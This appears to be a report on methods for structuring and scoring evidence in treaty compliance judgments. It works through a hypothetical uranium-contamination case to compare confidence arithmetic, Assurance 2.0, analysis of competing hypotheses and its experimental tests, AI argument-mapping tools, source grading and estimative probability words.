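Independence is a strong assumption, but analysts can calculate a minimum confidence without it by adding up the doubts. Five steps with a doubt of 0.05 each have a combined doubt of at most 0.25, so the confidence is at least 0.75, a minimum known as the Fréchet lower bound. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.75, if no two steps ever fail together, to 0.95, if all five fail in the same circumstances.

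For H2, some failures would probably coincide. Someone who forged the supplier's report would also have copied the serial number of the machine in the workshop, so steps 1 and 3 could fail together. This overlap raises confidence in the chain because, for the same doubt about each step, there are fewer situations in which at least one step fails.

The two calculations give similar results for short chains but not for long ones:

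| Steps, each at 0.95 | Confidence if independent | Minimum without independence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 |

These figures apply to the argument, not to the probability that H2 is true. Even if E3 is a forgery, the equipment may still have been contaminated. The state may have forged the document because it could not obtain a real one. The product of the figures for the steps is therefore the minimum confidence in the claim, provided those figures are right.

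Both rules also treat every statement as a link in a chain, which is wrong when several statements separately support the same point. If each of two laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting uranium, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.95 would give 0.90, as if the second laboratory had weakened the finding. The second result is valuable because the errors are independent, which they would not be if both laboratories' samples were collected with the same contaminated kit.

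### The dispute over confidence figures

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, specialists in safety arguments, developed a stricter approach to safety cases called Assurance 2.0. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), treats an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof. Authors have to write the premises and warrants so that the conclusion would follow if they were all true. Reviewers must still judge whether they are true, because valid form alone does not guarantee a true conclusion.

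Bloomfield and Rushby used the product and the sum of doubts to calculate confidence for years, but their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) no longer recommends either for general use. They found that both rules always gave a very low figure for the top claim and were "largely indifferent" to the shape of the argument. Earlier the same year, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) had still described the sum of doubts as a reasonable choice for small arguments with high confidence at each step. In the new method, assessors first establish whether the statements supporting a claim are different ways of checking the same thing, as with the two laboratories, or each cover a different part of the problem. The formula depends on the answer, and the old rules remain correct for some steps.

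Reviewers first check the logic, and whether the evidence and warrants are suitable. They then look for defeaters, and must either defeat each one or accept it as a remaining doubt with negligible risk. The argument has to be "indefeasible", which means that no credible new information would change the assessment. Assessors estimate confidence, as a subjective probability, only after the argument meets this standard. An aircraft manufacturer can meet the standard by running more tests, but a treaty body often could not, because the inspected state controls much of the information that might change the assessment.

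Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means, which is useful even without numbers. For E3, the "measured claim" would be that the report gives readings consistent with uranium, and the "useful claim" that the equipment carried uranium. The step from the first to the second depends on conditions, such as a properly calibrated instrument, which go into a separate "sideclaim" and are often the main source of remaining doubt. If an assessor puts the useful claim at 90% given the report, and the calibration at 95%, the confidence is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%.

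Graydon and Holloway doubt that such calculations are a sound basis for deciding whether a system may go into service. They examined twelve proposed techniques, most of which used either Bayesian networks (diagrams of how the probabilities of linked statements depend on each other) or Dempster–Shafer theory, which represents ignorance separately from disbelief. The proposers had usually supported a technique with one worked example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then changed them slightly to look for implausible results. They found some for nine of the twelve techniques. The papers on two others contained no example they could reproduce.

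A common fault was that good evidence elsewhere masked missing or contrary evidence. This can happen with an average, which one of the twelve techniques used in weighted form. If E3 turned out to be a forgery and confidence in step 1 of H2 dropped to zero, the average for the five steps would still be 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 that multiplication gives for the intact chain. Another fault was that results depended on arbitrary choices about how to define the hazards. In a simple average, an author could increase the weight of a well-supported claim just by splitting it into three.

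Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence from tests. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed steps in an argument, and their ratings differed from the technique's results by about one category on a five-point scale. But the researchers had used the same students' answers to set the technique's parameters, so the agreement may not carry over to other arguments. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy itself.

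Bloomfield and Rushby maintain that these counterexamples do not affect their new method. This is plausible, partly because a missing piece of evidence should stop the assessment at the logical stage, before anyone calculates a figure. But Graydon and Holloway also asked for controlled experiments or historical studies, and an argument about counterexamples cannot replace those. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. An analyst who wants H2 to reach 80% only has to raise each step from 95% to 96%, and no reviewer could show that 96% was wrong.

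Words can mislead as well as numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which contributed to its failure. As an example of misleading numbers, they cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

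The arithmetic is probably most useful to a treaty body for planning an investigation. If the supplier's crude test leaves step 4 at 50% and the other four steps stay at 95%, the chain comes to about 41%. An isotope comparison that raised step 4 to 99% would bring the chain to 81%, while authenticating the document to raise step 1 to 99% would bring it only to 42%. This difference is so large that the isotope comparison would still be the better choice if the individual figures were fairly rough. Publishing "81%" as the finding would require much more confidence in those figures.

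### Tests on people

Most research on whether argument maps improve reasoning comes from teaching. Charles Twardy reported in 2004 that students who learned computer-based argument mapping at the University of Melbourne gained more than three times as much in critical thinking as students taught by other methods. The study compared different courses rather than randomly assigned groups, and the mapping students practised a great deal, so some of the gain may come from the practice or the teaching. Twardy also observed that the maps often showed exactly how a student had gone wrong. For example, some students presented two halves of one reason as separate reasons, an error that an auditor would also look for in a bundle.

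In the late 2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a programme called CREATE. It paid several university teams to build online systems for intelligence analysts that combined structured techniques with collaboration among many people. The best-known structured techniques prescribe a fixed series of steps meant to prevent common errors, such as noticing only the evidence one expects.

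*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) tested that theory by comparing people who reasoned without help, people who followed a technique with a set order of steps, and people who used TRACE, a more flexible technique that did not impose an order. TRACE users produced higher-quality reasoning than both other groups. The researchers concluded that training in flexible methods may help analysts more than training in fixed sequences.

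Another CREATE team tested its platform, which combined joint drafting with a technique called "Contending Analyses", on professional analysts. *Improving Analytic Reasoning via Crowdsourcing and Structured Analytic Techniques* compared reports that groups wrote on the platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organisations' normal tools, and reported a large advantage for the platform. Because group members could also discuss the problem with each other, the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure.

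Both studies measured how well people reasoned, not whether they reached the right answer. A clear, balanced report can still be wrong, especially if someone has planted a false document. Neither study tested whether outsiders find more errors in a map than in prose, which is what a treaty body most needs to know. Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by writing a compliance judgment with ten deliberate flaws, giving it to half the reviewers as prose and half as a map, and counting the flaws each group finds.

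Until someone runs that test, the results support using the map as a format for the finished judgment rather than as a compulsory order of work. Analysts can start with any piece of evidence, as long as the finished map includes every step.

### AI systems that build the structures

Drawing a map by hand takes time, and a state evaluation covers thousands of documents. Three recent systems use language models to do parts of the work, and they leave quite different amounts of the reasoning to people.

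VisPile leaves analysts the most work. Coscia and Endert (2025) designed it over a year with members of the US intelligence community. It takes in a fixed collection of up to about a thousand text documents. A language model extracts simple facts in the form "John likes Sally", each linked to the documents it came from. Analysts drag documents into piles and have the model perform tasks on a pile, such as summarising events, listing people or answering a question. VisPile outputs summaries, answers and linked facts, but it has no boxes for warrants or defeaters, so analysts still have to build the argument.

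Six professional intelligence analysts each spent an hour using VisPile to explore 845 fictional news reports about a kidnapping. They liked getting a quick overview, and one praised the "lot of features for not reading documents". They also caught its language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, making up the meaning of an acronym, giving inconsistent answers and missing a fact that was in the collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind the models of 2026, which might make these errors less often. Coscia and Endert had no comparison group and did not measure whether analysts solved the case better or faster, so VisPile's effect on their conclusions is unknown.

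Two of VisPile's design choices would need care in treaty work. A button links each sentence of the model's answer to the most similar sentence in the documents, but similar wording does not show that the document supports the answer, as the tests of citations have shown. Coscia and Endert suggest that a fact may be more trustworthy if more documents contain it, but ten newspapers can repeat one leak, and an inspected state could arrange for them to do so.

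GroundWork, a system by Vink and colleagues, produces argument maps. An analyst uploads documents and enters a goal for the analysis. A language model splits each document into segments and labels the claims, grounds, warrants, backing, qualifiers and rebuttals it finds. It then reviews the warrants and checks each piece of evidence against the surrounding text. The analyst gets a fixed map of what the documents contain and a separate working map. The model can propose additions to the working map, but they take effect only after a person accepts them. This would let an auditor distinguish what the model suggested from what an analyst approved.

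Vink and colleagues demonstrated GroundWork on three problems. In one, a researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence for the claim and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. The argument therefore needs the warrant that results in mice carry over to people. This warrant appears in none of the six papers, so GroundWork marks it as inferred. The researcher narrows the claim to mice, which matches the evidence, since a large clinical trial of one such drug had failed. In another demonstration, when a lawyer temporarily removes one official report from a map, half of the supporting evidence disappears.

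They also showed the system to four experts: a data analyst, a business executive, a lawyer and an immunologist. All four recognised the parts of the map from their own work, but they worked through them in different orders. The lawyer usually starts with the claim, while the data analyst collects pieces until a picture forms. This agrees with Stromer-Galley's result about fixed sequences. The experts also said that two items in the same place in a map can deserve very different weight. A supreme court ruling outweighs any number of lower ones, and the immunologist did not regard papers without peer review as established evidence. In the workshop map, a laboratory result and a document supplied by the accused state would both appear as "evidence".

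The researchers recruited the four experts through their own professional networks, and the experts watched guided demonstrations of about an hour. The study did not compare GroundWork with other tools or report an error rate for the extraction. If the model mislabels a warrant or overlooks a rebuttal in a long document, the finished map may look just as orderly. Vink and colleagues warn that a coherent structure is not evidence of sound reasoning. GroundWork also has only limited support for claims that depend on a condition, such as "the particles match, if the laboratory used the same method for both samples".

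Analytica automates the most and is the only one of the three with a large numerical test. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, give it a question with competing answers, for example whether buying or betting against a share will pay off over the next year. For each answer, a language model builds a tree of simpler statements. Other AI agents research the statements at the ends of the branches and give each a score between 0 and 1. The system then works upwards, calculating each statement's score from those below it:

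score = constant + (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

A language model also chooses the weights. The output is a score and a written report for every statement in the tree, including the answer at the top. Users can change any score and see how the top score changes.

Cheng and colleagues ran Analytica on 736 events from financial and prediction markets, with a limit of ten end statements per tree. The events ended after the model's training data did. Choosing at random gave the best answer 48% of the time. The table compares three research agents working alone with the same agents inside a tree. It also includes an alternative rule that joins statements with AND, OR and NOT, where AND multiplies the scores.

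| Research agent | Alone | Tree with AND, OR and NOT | Tree with weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9% | 57.6% | 65.6% |
| Data-analysis notebook | 62.0% | 62.8% | 70.1% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63.0% | 66.3% | 71.1% |

Splitting the question improved the forecasts with every agent, and the weighted sum did better than the logical formulas. Cheng and colleagues explain that errors in individual scores tend to cancel out in a sum, and that no single input can change the result much. This is an advantage for market forecasts, which combine many weak signals.

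In a compliance judgment, a weighted sum could have a serious fault, because it can hide the failure of an essential step. If five statements each have a weight of 0.2 and the discovery of a forgery cuts one score from 0.95 to 0, the total falls by only 0.19. Graydon and Holloway criticised this masking, which can occur even when a method has good average accuracy on markets. An AI analyst could use weighted sums where evidence accumulates, but it would need a different rule for steps that the argument cannot do without. Someone would have to decide which steps those are, and the bundle should record the decision.

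Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Analytica works best when the statements are independent, and that it cannot guarantee that they are. The model may also assign poor weights. The accuracy figures measure only the final choice, so a tree could contain false statements or irrelevant branches and still be scored as correct. Cheng and colleagues could score every choice because each event had a known outcome, but few judgments about hidden nuclear work can ever be checked that way.

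## Comparing rival explanations in a matrix

The map for H2 left out the satellite images (E4). Analysts can avoid such gaps by using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). They enter every explanation and every item of evidence in one table, score each item against each explanation, and reject the explanations that the evidence contradicts most.

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), where he had worked. He thought most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they have enough. In his view, they overlook that much of the same evidence would also support other answers. In 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the misjudgments that preceded the invasion of Iraq, a US law required intelligence agencies to use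 structured techniques of this kind. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports that ACH became one of the best known.

### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the possible explanations, preferably in a group of people with different backgrounds.
2. List the evidence for and against each explanation, including assumptions and anything that should be there but is missing.
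3. Draw a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Go through it row by row, marking whether each item is consistent with each explanation, inconsistent with it or irrelevant to it.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary. Remove evidence that does not help to choose between them, but keep a separate list of what was removed.
5. Go down the columns and try to reject explanations. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
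6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if they were wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not only the leading one.
8. Name future observations that would show that events are taking a different course.

In the workshop case, the first step gives analysts a chance to consider that the earlier tenant may have used uranium lawfully. An explanation that nobody lists can't be chosen, however good the rest of the analysis is. Heuer also warns against dropping an explanation just because no evidence supports it yet. He gives the example of deception, which analysts should not expect to detect easily if a state has planned it well. They should therefore keep the possibility open until they have searched for signs of it systematically.

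In the second step, analysts ask what they would expect to see if an explanation were true. If the workshop carried out secret conversion (H1), somebody must have bought the necessary chemicals and disposed of the waste. If inspectors looked for evidence of both and found none, analysts should record that absence in its own row.

Heuer considers the third step perhaps the most important, because working along the rows shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning much more likely under one explanation than under another. He illustrates this with a patient's high temperature, which is good evidence that the patient is ill but little help in determining which illness they have.

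He recommends ACH especially for controversial questions, because the finished matrix leaves an "audit trail" of what the analysts considered and how they reached their judgment. He also calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process". These are separate claims, because a method could document a judgment well even when the judgment is poor.

### The workshop in numbers

Heuer lets analysts enter a probability in each cell instead of a plus or a minus. This is the probability that they would see the evidence if the explanation were true. The table gives invented probabilities for the workshop and marks a cell as inconsistent if its probability is 0.2 or lower.

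| Evidence | H1: secret conversion | H2: contaminated equipment | H3: laboratory mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: first sample shows uranium | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| E2: second laboratory confirms it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| E3: supplier's document | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E4: soil removed after the request for access | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Inconsistent cells** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

ACH rejects the laboratory mix-up and leaves secret conversion and contaminated equipment tied. The ratio of two cells in the same row shows how diagnostic the item is:

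likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence under one explanation ÷ chance of the evidence under another

For E1 the ratio is 1 for every pair, so it does not help to choose between these three explanations. E2 is nine times as likely under H1 or H2 as under H3, but it does not distinguish H1 from H2. Only E3 and E4 distinguish those two, but E3 favours contamination by 3 to 1 and E4 favours conversion by 3 to 1, so they cancel out.

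Bayes' rule combines these figures with a prior, which is how likely each explanation was before anyone considered the evidence. Suppose that analysts know from earlier cases that contamination is the most common reason for unexpected particles, and choose priors of 0.2 for H1, 0.6 for H2 and 0.2 for H3. They then multiply each prior by the figures in its column:

H1: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.01944

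H2: 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.05832

H3: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00072

Dividing each result by their sum, 0.07848, gives about 25% for H1, 74% for H2 and 1% for H3. Contamination is therefore three times as likely as conversion, although the two are tied in ACH. This is because the priors made contamination three times as likely, and the evidence didn't change that ratio. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would also have produced a tie, at 49% each.

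The choice of priors is therefore crucial. If analysts swapped the priors for H1 and H2, perhaps because the state had hidden a programme before, the probability of secret conversion would be 74%. Whether that is enough for a finding depends on the standard of proof. A treaty body may well prefer not to argue about priors in public, and with ACH it does not have to. But if the prior odds are not stated, readers of the matrix cannot tell that the four items of evidence did nothing to distinguish H1 from H2.

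Counting inconsistencies also loses information at the cut-off. If an analyst puts the chance of removed soil under H2 at 0.25 instead of 0.2, the cell no longer counts as inconsistent, and contamination moves from joint first to first alone. Under Bayes' rule, the same change raises its probability only from 74% to 78%.

The version of ACH that agencies now teach uses a finer scale but keeps part of the problem. Analysts rate each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), then add up only the negative ratings. Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one explanation has four ratings of +2 and one of −2, while another has one +1, one −1 and three zeros. The second ranks higher, although almost nothing supports it. The ranking also depends on how readily an analyst uses −2. Suppose five items weakly contradict explanation A, for a total of −5, and three items contradict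 B more strongly. An analyst who rates those three at −2 each gets −6 for B and prefers A. Another analyst who reads the evidence the same way but rates them at −1 each gets −3 for B and prefers B.

Heuer based the rule on the scientific practice of trying to refute a theory. Mandel and colleagues object that this suits general claims, such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Most questions in intelligence concern a particular event, and a single piece of evidence rarely rules out an explanation. In the workshop example, a state with nothing to hide would not usually remove soil, but it could have done so because it was building something.

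### When one document carries the result

Heuer's sixth step is easy to carry out with numbers. Analysts remove one item at a time and repeat the calculation.

| Item removed | Inconsistencies (H1, H2, H3) | Bayes' rule (H1, H2, H3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 3 | 25%, 74%, 1% |
| E1 | 1, 1, 3 | 25%, 74%, 1% |
| E2 | 1, 1, 2 | 23%, 69%, 8% |
| E3 | 0, 1, 2 | 49%, 49%, 2% |
| E4 | 1, 0, 2 | 10%, 89%, 1% |

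If the supplier's document (E3) turns out to be a forgery, contamination drops from 74% to 49%, level with secret conversion. In ACH, conversion then leads with no inconsistencies. The result between H1 and H2 depends on only two of the four items of evidence, and the accused state supplied one of those two. An auditor with limited time should start with the document. Authenticating the first laboratory result would not change this comparison.

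Deleting a forged document is often not enough, because the forgery is itself evidence. Suppose analysts put the probability that a state would forge such a document at 0.3 if it had carried out conversion and 0.1 under either of the other explanations. Replacing the E3 row with these figures gives 74% for conversion and 25% for contamination, the reverse of the original result. The 0.3 and 0.1 are open to dispute, but an analyst who only deletes the row in effect assumes that forgery is equally likely under all three explanations.

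The opposite error is to enter the same fact twice. If two companies photographed the same pit and each image got its own row, contamination would have two inconsistencies instead of one. Bayes' rule doesn't prevent this, because multiplying the rows assumes that they are independent under each explanation. The duplicate would lower the probability of contamination from 74% to about 50%. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH rated two perfectly correlated clues as if they were separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this error more common, possibly because users copied the pattern from one row to the next.

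### Tests on analysts and students

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months of experience on average. They randomly split them into two equal groups. One group took a course in ACH and had to use it. The other could work however it liked and took the course afterwards.

All participants had to judge which of four tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%), which of twelve features the detainee had, and how common each feature was in each tribe. For example, 90% of one tribe were under 40, but only 10% of another. If the features are treated as independent, the correct probabilities for the four tribes are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

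The analysts who used ACH were off by 26 percentage points per tribe on average, and the others by 21. Random answers would have been off by 33. The five-point gap could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that ACH made the analysts less accurate, but there was no sign of a benefit. Both groups did about equally badly at ranking the tribes by likelihood, which is what ACH is for. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their sum averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

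ACH did help the analysts judge how useful each feature was. When they rated the features after the task, the correlation between their ratings and a statistical measure of usefulness was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. The row-by-row comparison should train this skill, so the third step seems to work as Heuer intended.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, examined the written work of the same 50 analysts. As Karvetski and Mandel report, those who used ACH were less likely to take the tribes' shares of the population into account. These shares were the prior in this task, and ignoring them led to large errors. An analyst who ignored all twelve features and gave the four shares as the answer would have been off by only 9.5 points, less than half the error of either group.

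Dhami, Belton and Mandel also found that 80% of the analysts who were free to choose their method drew up a matrix of explanations and evidence. Most of those assigned to ACH used supporting evidence, although the method's rule is to count only inconsistencies. The experiment therefore tested the training and the rest of the procedure more than the effect of using a matrix.

A task with exact percentages is much tidier than real intelligence work. Karvetski and Mandel tried to get closer to that work in a study of 227 Canadian graduates recruited online. In six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check that called one of the two "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants. The statements carried NATO grades, which ranged from A1 (completely reliable source, completely credible information)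 to vaguer ones such as F3 (source whose reliability cannot be judged, possibly true information).

There was no correct answer, so Karvetski and Mandel checked whether the participants were consistent with themselves. Each participant had stated beforehand the probability they attached to each phrase and grade. On average, "likely" meant 68% and A1 meant 83%. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate what each person should have concluded under Bayes' rule.

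ACH did not significantly affect how close people came to that result, whether their two probabilities added up to 100%, or whether they chose the explanation they had just called more probable. Both groups were far too cautious, giving answers that were on average 13 points away from 50% when their own figures implied 33. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, with the two explanations exchanged. Answers differed between the halves of a pair by 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a small difference of borderline statistical significance.

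Participants using ACH also gave weight to evidence that should have had none. If someone believes an informant is right half the time, the informant's statement favours neither explanation. In the matrix, such statements still had about a third of the effect of perfectly reliable ones. Analysts in the workshop case would risk the same error if they marked an unverified document as "consistent with H2" based on its content, without considering whether they believe it.

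The layout of the matrix may matter as well. Researchers gave 161 people at a British university, mostly young students, twelve items of evidence on two explanations. Some saw a completed matrix in the usual ACH layout, some saw a completed matrix with the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns, and some read the same information as text. The task was designed so that people who relied only on supporting evidence would choose explanation A, and those who also considered contrary evidence would choose B. Most people who saw the ACH layout or the text chose A, while most who saw the explanations in rows chose B. The layout did not affect whether people noticed how credible the evidence was.

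The same researchers gave similar tasks, laid out only as ACH matrices, to 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. Two thirds weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH prescribes. When the credibility of the evidence changed, almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer. Only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence alone did so, but that group had just nine people. These results suggest that one-sided reading, the fault ACH is supposed to correct, is less common among analysts than Heuer assumed.

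Other experiments had similar results. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither the tendency to favour an initial view nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. Reviewers searching for tests of ACH found only six experiments, and concluded that the method as a whole does little or nothing to improve judgments. Mandel took part in several of these experiments, so they are not entirely independent of each other. The tasks were also short, and the researchers usually supplied the explanations, which left Heuer's first step untested. Still, if ACH greatly improved judgment, the six experiments would probably have detected it.

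### Correcting judgments afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers afterwards with arithmetic. First they replaced each set of probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100%. If an analyst in the workshop case gave 40%, 70% and 20%, a total of 130%, the correction would take ten points off each, leaving 30%, 60% and 10%. The correction reduced the average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of that further improvement.

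These figures are less impressive than they look, because Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. The more random answers are averaged, the closer the result comes to 25% for each tribe. Giving that answer for all four tribes would have produced an error of 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst's even after the correction. The average of all 50 analysts had a smaller error still, and its ranking of the tribes improved as the group grew, which did not happen with random answers. So the analysts did know something about the answer, and averaging helped reveal it.

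For a treaty body, the correction takes little effort and is probably worth making, since probabilities that add up to 177% cannot all be right. Averaging is harder to audit. If three analysts put the probability of secret conversion at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average is 40%, which none of them believes and no single line of reasoning supports. The bundle would need to include all three analyses along with the average, and an auditor would learn most from finding out why the third analyst disagreed.

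### What the matrix is worth as a record

Defenders of ACH can accept these results and still value the method for the record it leaves. The workshop matrix partly supports this argument, because critics who disagree about the conclusion can trace their dispute to two numbers. A critic who suspects the state of forging the supplier's document would object to the 0.2 for E3 under secret conversion, and might raise it to 0.6, the same as under contamination. That change would bring H1 and H2 level at about 50%. An expert for the accused state might object to the 0.2 for removed soil under H2, because a manager who feared blame for contaminated equipment could also have ordered the digging. With 0.5 in that cell, the probability of contamination rises to 88%.

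None of the experiments tested this use. They measured the judgment of the person who filled in the matrix, and a reviewer who reads it later has a different task. Mandel and colleagues reject the view, common in intelligence agencies, that analysts have nothing to lose by using ACH. They argue that it may lower the quality of the estimates. But an agency could let its analysts reach a judgment in their own way and require a matrix only when they present it.

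A greater problem is that the matrix may not show how the analysts reached their judgment. In the experiment with the tribes, analysts who recognised which features were useful were more accurate when they worked without ACH, but hardly any more accurate when they used it. The ACH users assessed the evidence well but then gave probabilities that did not follow from their assessment. Mandel and colleagues had not expected this and want others to repeat the test. If the result holds up, an auditor could find every cell of a matrix reasonable and still not know how the analysts reached their conclusion.

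Heuer insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision. He reasons that analysts who disagree with the result must have left out something that influences them, and should go back and add it. This is sensible advice for finding hidden assumptions, but it also lets an analyst who wants a particular answer keep adding rows until the matrix supports it. The finished matrix will look the same in both cases.

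A bundle can guard against this fairly easily. The agency can store each version of the matrix with its date and hash, so that an auditor sees which rows analysts added after the first result. It can list the items removed in the fourth step, because evidence that doesn't help distinguish between three explanations may become decisive when someone proposes a fourth. It can also state the priors and probabilities so that a program can recalculate the result, though the recalculation would be a certificate only for the arithmetic. If the analysts' final view differs from the calculated one, they should have to explain why in writing.

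### Language models with a library of techniques

An AI analyst can fill in a matrix in seconds, and a short program can make sure that the probabilities add up to 100%, but it is still unclear whether the procedure improves a model's analysis. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Before the Action*. They took 988 documents containing expert explanations, such as accident reports, accounts of computer failures and scientific papers, and used a language model to rewrite them without the conclusions. They then asked fifteen models to propose explanations worth investigating.

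Each model did this both in a single pass and with a choice of twelve structured techniques, including ACH, several of which it could apply in sequence. Another language model compared the answers in pairs on criteria such as how well the facts supported the explanations and how much the explanations differed from each other. The researchers converted the results into chess-style ratings. Human experts who judged 1,500 pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order.

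Across the fifteen models, the techniques scored about the same on average as the plain prompt. Nine models improved and six got worse. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model with the plain prompt, gained the most, at 88 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58. Weak models did not generally benefit more than strong ones. For comparison, the best and worst models were more than 300 points apart.

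The results behind the average differ by subject. With the techniques, twelve of the fifteen models improved on official investigations of transport and chemical accidents, the cases most like a nuclear inspection, but thirteen got worse on biomedical research. One possible reason is that the accident cases allowed any number of explanations, while the biomedical cases required a single main idea, so a procedure for comparing rivals was less useful. The judge also agreed less closely with human experts on the biomedical cases.

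These results don't show whether ACH helped or hurt, because the models chose their own techniques from the twelve, and the ratings measured how good the proposed explanations looked, not whether the models could tell which was true. A direct test would give a model cases with known outcomes, once with a plain prompt and once with Heuer's eight steps, and compare the probabilities it assigned to the true explanation. Some of the cases should contain a forged document, because a treaty body has the most to lose in such cases.

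Zhong and colleagues noticed that some models worked out several plausible explanations in their intermediate steps and then dropped most of them from the final answer. In the workshop case, the model might consider the earlier tenant, find no evidence either way, and submit a matrix with only three columns. An auditor who saw only the matrix would not know that the model had considered a fourth explanation. The agency should therefore keep the intermediate lists and use a program to report any explanation that disappears between the first draft and the last without a stated reason.

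## Stating how strong the evidence is and how strong it must be

The workshop matrix put the probability of secret conversion at 25%. A treaty body that receives this figure also needs to know how far to trust the sources behind it and whether 25% is high enough to justify acting. Intelligence services and international investigators have developed conventions for both questions, but these conventions work less well than their neat scales make it seem.

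### Grading the source and the report

British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. The code gives each item a letter for its source and a digit for its content. The table paraphrases the labels in the reference file *Admiralty Scale*.

| Letter | Source | Digit | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Other sources confirm it |
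| B | Reliable in most cases | 2 | Likely to be true |
| C | Reliable to a fair degree | 3 | May be true |
| D | Mostly unreliable | 4 | Open to doubt |
| E | Not reliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | No basis for judging the source | 6 | No basis for judging the content |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the digit reflects how likely this particular statement is to be true. The instructions that Dragos reproduces require users to judge the two separately, because an informant with an excellent record can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. The supplier's document (E3) might get F3, since nobody at the agency has dealt with the supplier and the content is possible but unconfirmed.

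A rating of 5 applies to information that contradicts earlier reports or conflicts markedly with a target's established behaviour. This definition is awkward for treaty work because it could fit the first true report of a hidden programme in a state with a clean record.

People who assign the grades mostly choose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, which suggests that they do not judge the letter and the number separately. Readers have trouble with the grades too. In a 1975 test, US Army captains chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, based on reports with different grades, and separately gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, the probabilities conflicted with the choice or did not settle it.

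A more recent experiment with 74 Canadian and British analysts compared A5, an improbable report from a completely reliable source, with E1, a confirmed report from an unreliable one. The analysts rated E1 as more likely to be accurate but A5 as more trustworthy. Readers may use the same grade differently depending on what they think they are being asked, so a bundle should include the reasons for a grade.

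### Probability words and percentages

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires US intelligence analysts to choose their probability words from two fixed sets and strongly discourages them from mixing the two.

| Term | Alternative | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
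| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, secret conversion at the workshop is "unlikely" and contamination, at 74%, is "likely". The words are coarse enough that new evidence could raise the probability of secret conversion from 25% to 44% without changing the word in the report.

The case for fixing the meanings of probability terms goes back to Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but a State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the text, the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%.

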